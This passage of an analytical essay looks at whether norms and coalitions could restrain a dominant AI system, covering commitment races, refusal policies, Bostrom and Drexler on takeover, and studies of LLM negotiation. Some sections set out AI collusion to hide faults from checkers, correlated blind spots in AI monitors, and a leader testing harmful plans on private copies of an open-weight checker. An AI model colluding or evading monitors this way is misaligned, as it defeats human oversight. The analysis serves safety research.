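Whether both sides keep the pact depends on the size of the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, winning is worth 1 in every later period and losing reduces a side's payoff by 4.

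| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Does the laggard prefer the pact? | Does the leader prefer the pact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it has a good chance of overtaking the leader | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it has too little to fear from a race |

So only a gap of 2 works here. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, no gap works, because the leader no longer fears the race enough to share anything. The pattern also depends on how useful ordinary discoveries are. If their benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own, which ends the race without a pact.

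Sharing technology with the laggard can sustain an agreement not to race where paying it money fails. Money does not close the gap, so the leader moves further ahead each year until it no longer has any reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and will want to resume racing before then. The leader expects that and will stop paying even earlier, so the agreement unravels before it starts. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. In the model, the agreement sometimes survives even if the leader cannot detect secret research by the laggard, or the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

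Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states agreed not to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first draft agreed by the Americans and Soviets did not include this exchange. Other states insisted on it, some of which could have built a bomb within a decade. The parallel is imperfect because some scholars deny that the treaty was such a bargain, and there is evidence that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons.

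The pact has a more serious limit as a way to discipline a rising agent. It prevents a race by guaranteeing that the leader will reach transformative AI first, and neither side has any further moves after that. The laggard's threat to resume racing therefore protects it only until then. In the model, the laggard then suffers a fixed loss, which it can weigh against years of free technology. A state that feared for its survival would be much less willing to make this trade unless the leader had also bound itself in some way.

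### Punishing an agent that would have done no wrong

Preventive action punishes an agent for what it might do. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival weighs a certain loss from conflict now against the risk of a much greater loss later. If it would lose 20 in a conflict and 100 by losing its independence, it attacks whenever it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to be aggressive. If losing its independence would mean a loss of 1,000, any chance above 2% is enough. If the chance is 3%, 97 of every 100 such attacks would hit a leader that would have done no harm. The rival's reasoning is sound, but it attacks more innocent leaders when it has more to lose.

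Milder measures do less damage each time but may be used more often. If a state expects to lose 2 instead of 20 by delaying a project with a cyberattack, a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 is enough for it to act. Using cyberattacks more often may still be better than war, especially if the delay gives both sides time to negotiate. It would be worse if an attack convinced a restrained government that it would be safe only after winning.

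Preventive action also weakens the rule it is supposed to protect. If a rising state expects sabotage however it behaves, it has a strong reason to hide its progress and hurry. To the target, preventive sabotage may look exactly like the coercion the coalition claims to oppose.

A coalition can avoid some of this by making a rule against steps towards dominance, such as fully automating AI research or refusing inspection of large data centres. Agents would know in advance what the coalition would punish and could avoid doing it. The coalition must make the rule while it is still strong enough to enforce it. Even then, an agent that planned no harm might refuse inspection to keep rivals from copying its technology, and a coalition that took every refusal as proof of guilt would punish it.

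## Would a norm against coercion restrain the most capable AI system?

If nobody stops a rising AI system in time, it may end up far ahead of all the others. They could then no longer enforce a norm against coercion, so it would protect them only if the leader had its own reasons to follow it. Some AI safety researchers expect that the leader would have such reasons, because an agent gains nothing by threatening others who refuse to give in.

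### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes the danger that such refusal should remove. He calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. They threaten anyone who seems likely to yield without retaliating, and they yield to credible threats themselves unless they fear that yielding will invite many more.

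When two of these agents meet, each wants to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. Kokotajlo adds that the order depends on what the agents know, not on clock time, so an agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Learning about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, and both sides may commit early, while they still understand little.

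He gives several reasons why AI systems might do this more than people do. People can rarely make an unbreakable lifelong vow, but an AI system might make one by changing its own code. Some AI bullies may also be hard to retaliate against.

A norm of refusing and punishing coercive demands should make them unprofitable. Kokotajlo thinks a bully that meets enough agents who follow such a norm will waste resources and may provoke them all to unite against it. But he also shows how the norm could start a war. In his example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies heavily, then discover years later that they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

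The two rules can give quite different divisions. Suppose two sides divide $10, but one of them has no use for more than $5. Nash's rule gives each side $5. The other rule gives each side two-thirds of the most it could use, so one gets $6.67 and the other $3.33. If each side accepts the rule that favors it, each could sincerely regard the other as the bully.

### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, proposed a milder form of refusal, which Mikhail Samin explains in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10. The other can accept it, or reject it and leave both with nothing. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair and gets an offer of $4. Always rejecting such offers would discourage them, but the player would lose the $4 each time. Under Yudkowsky's policy, the player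 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets $6 a little less than five times in six, which averages just under $5, so a fair offer would have earned slightly more.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (slightly below) | Proposer's average (slightly below) | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
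| $1 | $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

The player responds the same way whether or not the proposer has already committed to the offer, so committing early gains the proposer nothing. The policy also makes disagreements about fairness less dangerous. If one side demands $6.67 and the other thinks $5 is fair, they fail to agree about a quarter of the time, but they do not go to war.

In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver gains 5 by forcing the other to swerve and loses 100 in a crash, while the fair outcome gives each driver 2. The crash is so bad that even a 3% chance of the other driver refusing to swerve lowers the threatening driver's average payoff to 1.85, less than the fair 2.

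Kokotajlo accepted most of this reasoning. He agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases gracefully, but he was not confident that the AI systems people build would. Standard theories of rational choice recommend the best response to whatever others have already committed to, which often means giving in. Developers might build a system on such a theory, or the system might learn to reason this way early on because it works well in settings with no other agents. By the time the system could see the problem, it might already have made binding commitments.

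Kokotajlo also conceded that rules against exploitation may fail against a much more intelligent opponent. An opponent that can simulate an agent in detail could search for a kind of exploitation that the agent's rule doesn't recognise.

The policy also leaves the proposer only slightly worse off for making an unfair demand, so a few responders who always give in can make such demands profitable. If one responder in ten always gives in, and the proposer can't tell which, a demand for $9 brings in $9 from that responder and almost $5 on average from each of the others. The overall average is about $5.40, more than the $5 from a fair split. To prevent this, the other nine would have to accept only about half the time instead of 56%. If half of all responders always gave in, the rest would have to accept only 11% of the time. The policy therefore works best when nearly everyone follows it, and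 a shared norm could help bring that about.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* raises a related objection, that the chance of acceptance tempts over-optimistic opponents to make low offers and hope for luck. If bargaining lasts several rounds, a proposer could also demand $9, succeed about five times in nine, and offer an even split whenever the first demand failed, making about $7.20 on average. Samin proposes rejecting every early offer and applying the policy only to the last one. But people also improve their offers for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought, and the responder may be unable to tell them from people exploiting the policy.

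One reader of Samin's essay objected that threateners and their targets face the same problem. Targets want a reputation for never giving in, so that nobody threatens them, while threateners want a reputation for always carrying out their threats, so that targets give in. Cooperation among targets might favour them, but other differences might favour the threateners. So it is unclear which habit would prevail among AI systems, even if all were highly intelligent.

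### Taking instead of threatening

In the ultimatum game, a proposer gets nothing if the other player refuses the offer, but a much stronger agent may still get something after a refusal. The illustration below does not come from Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky or Samin.

Suppose a leading AI system and several weaker ones have 10 units to divide. The leader could take 7 by force, using up 1 unit in the process, which would leave it with 6 and the others with 3. If it demands 6.5, the others can accept or refuse, but they can't push its result below 6, even though the refusal policy was supposed to hold it below 5.

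How well refusal works depends on how much the leader loses by using force. In the next table, the leader demands 6 and takes 7 by force whenever the others refuse. The last column shows how often the others can accept the demand and still keep the leader's average below the fair share of 5.

| Cost of taking 7 by force | Leader's net gain from force | Highest chance of acceptance that works |
|---|---|---|
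| 7 | 0 | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 2 or less | 5 or more | None |

If w is the leader's net gain from force, the others must accept with a probability below (5 − w)/(6 − w). As the leader's methods improve and it loses less by using force, the others have to refuse more often and suffer more seizures. Once using force reduces the leader's payoff by 2 or less, refusal no longer works.

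At that point the leader's demand may not even count as a threat. Another comment on Samin's essay points out that a lender who repossesses a house when the borrower stops paying is acting in its own interest, so the borrower would be foolish to ignore the warning. Samin agreed. He also thinks an agent should get out of the way of a falling boulder, unless somebody turned themselves into a boulder to make the agent move. A leader that gains 6 by force would use force whether or not it expected the others to give in. By Samin's reasoning, they should then accept 3.5 instead of holding out for 5 and ending up with 3. They should hold out only if the leader built up its strength to make them yield, and they may be unable to tell whether it did.

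The two sides can also disagree in good faith about what is fair. Using force would waste 1 unit, so the leader may propose that they avoid a fight and split the saved unit equally, which gives it 6.5 and the others 3.5. This is the Nash solution if both sides start from what they would have after a fight. The others may answer that nobody is entitled to start from what they could take by force, and that the fair division is 5 each. Both sides use the same formula, but the leader's starting point reflects its strength.

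*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) distinguishes norms from domination. A norm depends on several parties expecting one another to comply, and on restraint or enforcement that works in more than one direction. A rule is domination if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no loss to itself. By this standard, a division that gives the leader 6.5 because it could take 7 would be domination, even if everyone accepted it peacefully.

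An anti-coercion norm that covers only threats would therefore leave the leader free to seize what it wants. The norm has to forbid seizure too, and someone has to penalize it. In the example, the others would have to reduce the leader's net gain from seizure by more than 1 unit, by hurting it or withholding something it needs, before refusal could work again.

### Reasons to keep a rule that nobody can enforce

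The leader may depend on the agents it could rob. If seizure also ended trade worth 1.5 to the leader, its net gain would fall from 6 to 4.5. The others could then make a demand for 6 unprofitable by accepting it less than a third of the time. But once the leader has replaced them, as the city did when it found new merchants, it can rob them without losing that trade.

The leading system may also be unsure that it is the strongest, or will remain so. If keeping the norm gives it 5 and breaking the norm gives it 6, then a chance of more than 5% that a stronger agent will later make it lose 20 for the violation is enough to deter it. That agent might be a secret rival or a more advanced successor. The argument assumes that the stronger agent would find out what the leader had done, would care about it and would otherwise have treated the leader better. Uncertainty can also have the opposite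 effect, since a leader that fears being overtaken has a reason to sabotage its rivals now.

Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more agents whose preferences dominate at the scale of the cosmos. They might be distant civilisations, superintelligent machines, the operators of a simulation in which humans live, or gods. If such agents share norms, even the strongest AI system on Earth would be a junior member of a larger society. It might meet these agents one day, or already be inside their simulation. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system would be better than humans at working out what these norms are and what reasons there are to follow them.

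*What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that the argument needs a long chain of assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a recognisable way and able to coordinate over vast distances. They must have stable preferences about places they don't control, those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and an AI system must be able to discover them. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

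A one-third chance could still restrain a cautious leader with a great deal to lose. But the leader would also need to know what the norms require. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh its members' wishes, one of which gives more powerful civilisations more votes. A norm based on that weighting might let the strong take more. He also warns that some self-interested reasons for good behaviour depend on uncertainty that may not last. A leader might behave well while unsure of its place in the cosmos, and stop once it has learned more.

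Reputation might restrain the leader if others choose whom to deal with. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can also help the threatener, by making others fear or respect it and making its later threats more credible. It still predicts that the reputational effects will be bad for the threatener in most cases, though it calls this far from clear. A bad reputation probably does the leader less harm as its advantage grows, because an agent with many equals loses partners when it behaves ruthlessly, but if nobody can resist it, its victims may only give in sooner. Patell and Guest also doubted that reputation would restrain a dominant state.

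Finally, the leader's developers might have built it to keep the norm for its own sake. Bostrom gives the example of a passenger sharing a sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open, who may have a moral reason to leave it open even if strong enough to close it against their wishes. Unlike the other reasons, this one does not weaken as the leader grows stronger. But Bostrom adds that a superintelligence might comply with moral reasons only if it has moral motivations, and nobody can yet reliably give an AI system such motivations.

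Other agents would have difficulty checking whether the most capable system intended to coerce them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* explains that early AI safety researchers often imagined machines reading one another's code. Systems built by present methods may be too opaque for that. Scientists, who each have billions of neurons, have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still cannot explain most of its behaviour. Even if the most capable system let others inspect it, it could already have prepared something harmful elsewhere. Its greater ability also makes it easier to hide its intentions from the agents that most need to know them.

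The same essay considers a central arbitrator that several AI systems would build together to verify promises, with far more computing power than any other system. It would probably have no other goals, and no single builder could secretly bias it. The arbitrator could check the leader only if it were more capable than the leader, so the other systems would have to trust the arbitrator instead. They would also have to build it before the leader was strong enough to stop them.

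Even a sincere leader could cause harm by enforcing the norm. If it defined bullying in its own way, as in Kokotajlo's example, it could punish weaker agents for demands that they thought reasonable, and nobody could overrule it. After Waterloo, France and its former enemies enforced a rule of their own in Spain in much the same way.

### How language models treat weaker counterparts

*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) paired language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, against each other in several negotiation games. Some of the strongest models consistently dominated and systematically exploited weaker ones, even though biases and flaws in reasoning persisted in frontier models.

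*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examined a supply-chain game in which the two sides had different information. More capable models created more value to share, but how the two sides divided it varied markedly by model provider, and this could outweigh differences in capability. Training choices may therefore affect how much a model takes from its counterpart, which gives some hope to developers who want to build in restraint. But the result does not show that any model held back on principle. The division also depended on the model versions tested, so it may change when companies update their models.

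Weaker models in the same experiments made most of the agreements that the study classed as unsafe, and this pattern recurred across three levels of capability and roughly three generations of models. Weaker agents may therefore lose partly through their own mistakes. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's policy because the weaker side has to carry it out, which means judging what is fair, estimating what the other side would gain and refusing with the right probability.

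*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a related weakness in models bargaining over several issues at once. The models could mostly work out what the other side wanted, but they did not use this knowledge to plan their concessions. Opening offers influenced them strongly, and they tended to accommodate the other side step by step. A template that made them spell out proposed exchanges produced clearer offers but no better results. This supports Kokotajlo's doubt that real systems will follow a careful refusal policy, at least for the models tested. An agent so easily swayed by opening offers would find it hard to follow Samin's advice to reject every early offer.

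*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the bargaining strength of buyers and sellers, giving each either a good alternative to a deal and plenty of time, or a poor alternative and little time. The models mostly did not adjust their bargaining to suit their position. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak. OpenAI's o4-mini, playing the buyer, made its largest concessions when it held the advantage. Only GPT-4.1-nano was clearly firmer when strong, scoring 0.71 on a measure of rigidity, compared with 0.54 when weak.

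These models probably conceded more than they had to because they failed to use their advantage, though this may look like respect for a norm. A more capable model might not make the same mistake. The models also date from 2025, and much stronger systems have since replaced them.

All four studies concern bargaining, in which a model can exploit its counterpart without threatening it or taking anything by force. A direct test would give the stronger model a rule against coercion and a way to profit by breaking it, then vary whether anyone could punish it. If the model kept the rule only when punishment was possible, that would suggest it was avoiding the penalty. If it kept the rule in both cases, that would be some evidence that it held the norm, provided it did not suspect a test. Research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to include such an experiment.

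## Could many less capable AI systems check a far superior one?

A leading AI system with no dependable reason of its own to keep a norm might still keep it if the other systems together were strong enough to punish violations. The researchers Nick Bostrom and Eric Drexler disagree about whether they would be. Bostrom thinks the first project to build a *superintelligence*, a system far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could probably overcome everyone else. Drexler thinks a world with many highly capable systems could contain any one of them if it prepared in time.

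### When a lead of a few months is enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the first project to reach the *crossover*, the point after which a system's own work improves it more than all outside help does, would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. After the crossover, each improvement speeds up the next, so a project that passed it months before its nearest rival could be far ahead when the rival got there, and could stop the rival from catching up.

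The size of the advantage depends on how much progress the leader makes during its lead. The table gives an illustrative calculation for a rival that follows the leader's path exactly four months behind.

| Time in which capability doubles | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 times |
| Four months | 2 times |
| One month | 16 times |
| One week | More than 100,000 times |

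If capabilities added up, ten such rivals could together match the leader unless capability doubled in less than about five weeks. Bostrom and Daniel Kokotajlo both think a decisive advantage is likely even if capability grows more slowly than that. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses historical cases to argue against the common view that coalitions would counterbalance the leader, though he calls this at best one argument among many.

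The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more doubtful in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. If it became ten thousand times more productive, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. A project that began with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same fraction. Christiano also thought it much more likely that an economically dominant firm would have many of its assets confiscated by force than that a productive firm could steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

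He did accept that a sudden change in what counts as valuable could produce a decisive advantage. If the ability to do AI research quickly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%. Another participant replied that the leader would not need to outproduce the world, because it could steal, or could break up the cooperation between its opponents. Both points weaken the comparison with total output, because a leader has to beat only the opponents who manage to act together, and only in the fields that decide the contest.

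### Drexler's prepared world

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from Bostrom's test for a "superpower". An agent has one only if its abilities in some field, such as hacking or strategy, substantially exceed "the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". This test is close to the definition of a predominant state. Drexler infers that an AI system could be enormously capable by present standards and still have no superpower, because others might be enormously capable too.

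Drexler expects any one system to exist among many of comparable ability, because once developers have trained a system, they can run many copies of it and use the same methods to train others for different tasks. He also thinks automated research can deliver superhuman design, planning and security work as separate services before anyone builds a single agent that does everything. Defenders could then use those services before such an agent exists.

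In Drexler's plan, AI systems would compete in simulations to invent attacks and defences, under conditions that favour the attackers. Defenders would build the successful defences on a large scale before any dangerous agent existed. They would then watch for the physical resources an attacker would need, such as factories or weapons, and step in when someone assembled too many. A hostile system could still plan an attack but would lack the means to carry it out. Drexler adds that mathematicians can already prove that some operating systems are secure. An attacker could still get in by other means, such as deceiving a person who holds the password.

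Drexler and Bostrom disagree largely about timing and about how widely the best systems spread. Drexler agrees that automated AI research could open a large and potentially decisive gap between the first and second competitors. He also accepts that rapid progress with proprietary tools might concentrate the strongest capabilities in one organisation. In Bostrom's scenario, this happens before the defences are ready.

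Drexler leaves one drawback of his plan largely unexplored. A security service that can watch and overpower every possible attacker is itself stronger than everyone else. He wants it to be impartial, but whoever controls it would face the same temptation as any other predominant agent.

### What numbers can replace

Many weaker systems can replace a stronger one most easily when a task splits into separate attempts and a single success is enough. Checking is such a task. If each of n checkers has an independent chance q of noticing a fault in the leader's work, the chance that at least one notices it is

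1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance that one checker notices the fault | With 10 checkers | With 100 checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hundred poor checkers can do better than one good one. But adding more of them doesn't help catch a fault that none of them can detect, and the system most likely to produce such faults is a far superior one.

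False alarms add up in the same way. If each of a hundred checkers independently objects to 1% of harmless actions, at least one will object to about 63% of them. Adding checkers therefore helps most where someone can easily test an objection, for example by running a piece of code to see whether it leaks data. When the leader proposes a new drug or a military plan, testing an objection may take years or happen too late.

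The results of experiments with teams of AI agents also depend on the task. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which one agent divides a question among several others. On the company's internal test, the system scored 90% higher than a single agent running the same model as the team's leader, but it processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. In a related analysis of web searches, the amount of text processed explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic also found that switching to a better model improved performance more than doubling the older model's processing budget did.

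*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google, MIT and elsewhere, compared teams with single agents across 180 configurations while holding total processing equal. On a financial analysis task that divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Agents that worked separately without checking one another multiplied errors about 17 times, compared with about 4 times under a coordinator.

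Many weaker systems might therefore match a stronger one at searching software for weaknesses but not at designing a long campaign. These experiments compared teams with agents of similar ability, so they provide little evidence about a team facing a much more capable agent.

### When the checkers miss the same things

The formula requires the checkers to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

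| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using checkers from several companies therefore gives less protection than it appears to, and that protection may shrink as models improve.

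Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used an AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none, which is roughly the share that five or six independent firms would have left out. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, in which case the models agreed for a good reason and the 20% figure overstates their shared error.

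If a fifth of all faults fell into a blind spot that every checker shared, no number of checkers could catch more than 80% of faults. The leader could also search for the blind spot if a checker were an *open-weight* model, one whose trained network anyone can download. It could run copies of the checker in private and try harmful plans until the copies approved one. For that plan, q would be close to zero, however well the checker had done in ordinary tests.

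Weak checkers can also misjudge good work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. A coalition of weaker AI systems could likewise underrate a stronger leader and punish it for correct answers.

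### Crowds against chess champions

A 1999 chess game was a small test of whether many weaker players can hold off a stronger one. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played a crowd that voted online for one move a day. Microsoft, which organised the game, counted more than 50,000 voters. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes how four young players each recommended a move independently. The crowd resigned after 62 moves, but Kasparov said he often could not tell who was winning.

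Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* attributes the crowd's strong play against Kasparov to organisation. An earlier, less organised crowd had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov. In 1999 one of the advisers, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, collected ideas from the public forum and from strong players, and published a tree of possible moves with the best replies to each. From move 10 to move 50 the crowd always played the move she recommended. It played well even though Kasparov could read much of its discussion.

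A crowd did better in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game ended in a draw after 32 moves. On the fifth move, 35% of the voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and that move fell only 700 votes short of being played. Five coaches advised the crowd, which later organised its discussion around spotting such blunders in advance.

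Other crowds have lost. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*, mentions that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Carlsen also drew with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Across these six games, including Karpov's, the single player won four and drew two.

The gap in ability was modest. A reader of Nielsen's essay put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov, so she would be expected to score about 9% to 15% against him in ordinary play. The slow pace also reduced his advantage, because everyone could consult books and try out moves on a board. Any phone in 2025 could run a chess program stronger than Carlsen, so if some voters consulted one, the draw is weaker evidence of the crowd's own ability.

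A chess match mentioned in Grace's reading group is closer to the case of a superior machine. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older chess program, lost 3½ to ½ to the best program of the time. The older program was rated about 240 points lower, so its expected score alone was 0.8 out of 4. Four games are too few to measure what Naroditsky added, but he clearly did not close the gap.

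Chess also leaves out most of what makes a strong agent hard to discipline. Both sides start with equal forces and take turns, so the champion can't use greater speed to make ten moves while the crowd decides on one. He can't bribe voters, attack the forum or take the coaches' pieces for himself, and voters risk nothing by opposing him.

### Would the weaker systems side with the leader?

Checkers might see a fault and not report it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which reprints a section of his earlier report, Drexler argues that designers can make collusion among AI systems fragile.

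| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| The scheme works even if some refuse | One refusal exposes it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different or opposed ones |
| They can communicate freely | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
| They deal repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little |

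The number of systems matters because hiding a fault can require all of them to keep quiet. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 50 to each system if every one keeps quiet and nothing otherwise, while reporting it brings a guaranteed 10. Suppose also that each system thinks every other has an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet. With two systems, silence is worth 45 on average, so neither reports. With 20, it is worth less than 7, so each does better by reporting.

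Critics reply that systems much more intelligent than their designers would notice that they all gain from silence, and could predict one another well enough to rely on it. If each were 99% sure that any other would stay silent, silence would be worth about 41 even with 20 systems. Giving the systems different goals may not prevent this. Two systems that want different futures can still both prefer dividing the world between them to being switched off by humans. They would have no reason to cooperate only if one's gain were exactly the other's loss.

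Drexler answers that this assumes unified agents with long-term plans. In his design, AI systems would do limited tasks, and humans would choose among competing proposals. But many AI products now run on a few general models, so checkers may well be copies of one another, or of the system they are checking. A system that expects its copies to decide as it does has reason to be nearly certain that they will stay silent.

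Drexler's safeguards stop AI systems from talking freely, seeing much or dealing with each other more than once. These limits make it difficult for the systems to collude with a dangerous leader, but also to organise against one, so humans would have to do the organising, which would be slower.

The leader might also offer the weaker systems a place on its side. Participants in Grace's reading group argued over the example of the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which a few hundred Spaniards succeeded partly because many local enemies of the Aztecs joined them and partly because of the diseases the Spaniards brought. One participant remarked that these allies wrongly expected to keep a favoured position afterwards. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might similarly look like a war between human factions, one of them advised by an AI system.

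Suppose a leader has 40 units of strength and six others have 10 each, so together the six outweigh it 60 to 40. If two of them change sides, the leader is ahead 60 to 40. An AI leader may not need to persuade them, because it could break into their computers and take control. If the six ran on two underlying models, three on each, a single successful argument or attack might win over three at once and put the leader ahead 70 to 30.

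In the balance-of-power models, a potential ally refuses to help the strongest state gain more than half of all resources because it fears being destroyed next. An AI system that did not care about its own survival would lack this reason to refuse. The company or government that controls the system may decide whether it helps, and could side with the stronger system for gain, as Bavaria did when it fought for Napoleon and received territory and a royal title.

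Researchers have begun to test whether language models will give up resources to punish one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had copies of the same model decide how much to give each other, with each gift doubled in value for the recipient. In one version, an agent could instead spend resources to take away twice as much from the other. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this option to reach higher payoffs, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit from it.

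*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, had models play a public goods game. They chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could give up some of their own payoff to sanction others. Some ordinary models sustained high contributions, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated much less. Better reasoning may help a model see that it can leave enforcement to others, as each of the five states did when the province fell. The players in both studies had equal power, so neither shows whether models would punish a stronger agent that could retaliate. Much more capable models have since replaced those used in both studies.

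### How large are the leads now?

How long a system stays ahead depends on which rivals it is compared with. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and leads over the nearest rival have generally been shorter since. The lead over open-weight models is easier to measure, and it matters for Drexler's argument because many different people can run them.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of capability, which combines many tests, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The gap is larger in some fields directly relevant to conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched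 the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they know. Some of the difference may instead come from outside companies running the open models badly. If Epoch's general index had the same bias, the four-month gap would be seven or eight months.

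AI models can improve a great deal in seven months. On Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

The index also measures a model's capability without accounting for how many copies its owner can run. Suppose the leader's model succeeds at 50% of attempts to find a flaw in some software and a follower's succeeds at 40%. If the leader has enough chips for a million attempts and the follower has enough for 100,000, the leader finds 500,000 flaws and the follower finds 40,000. The leader's success rate is 1.25 times the follower's, but the leader finds 12.5 times as many flaws.

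A follower can stay close to the leader on the index with much less computing power, because repeating an advance usually takes fewer resources than making it. It may learn from published methods or train on the leader's answers. Its small lag then shows how well it can imitate, and may be a poor guide to how fast it could advance if the leader stopped publishing and selling access.

Unequal access can also widen the gap. A company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or offer the most dangerous capabilities only to a few approved customers. That lead would not appear in public tests. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but running many copies of a large one requires expensive chips. Weaker developers often rent these chips from a few large cloud companies, some of which also build leading AI systems. A cloud company that owned the strongest system could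 shut down part of the coalition by ending the rentals.
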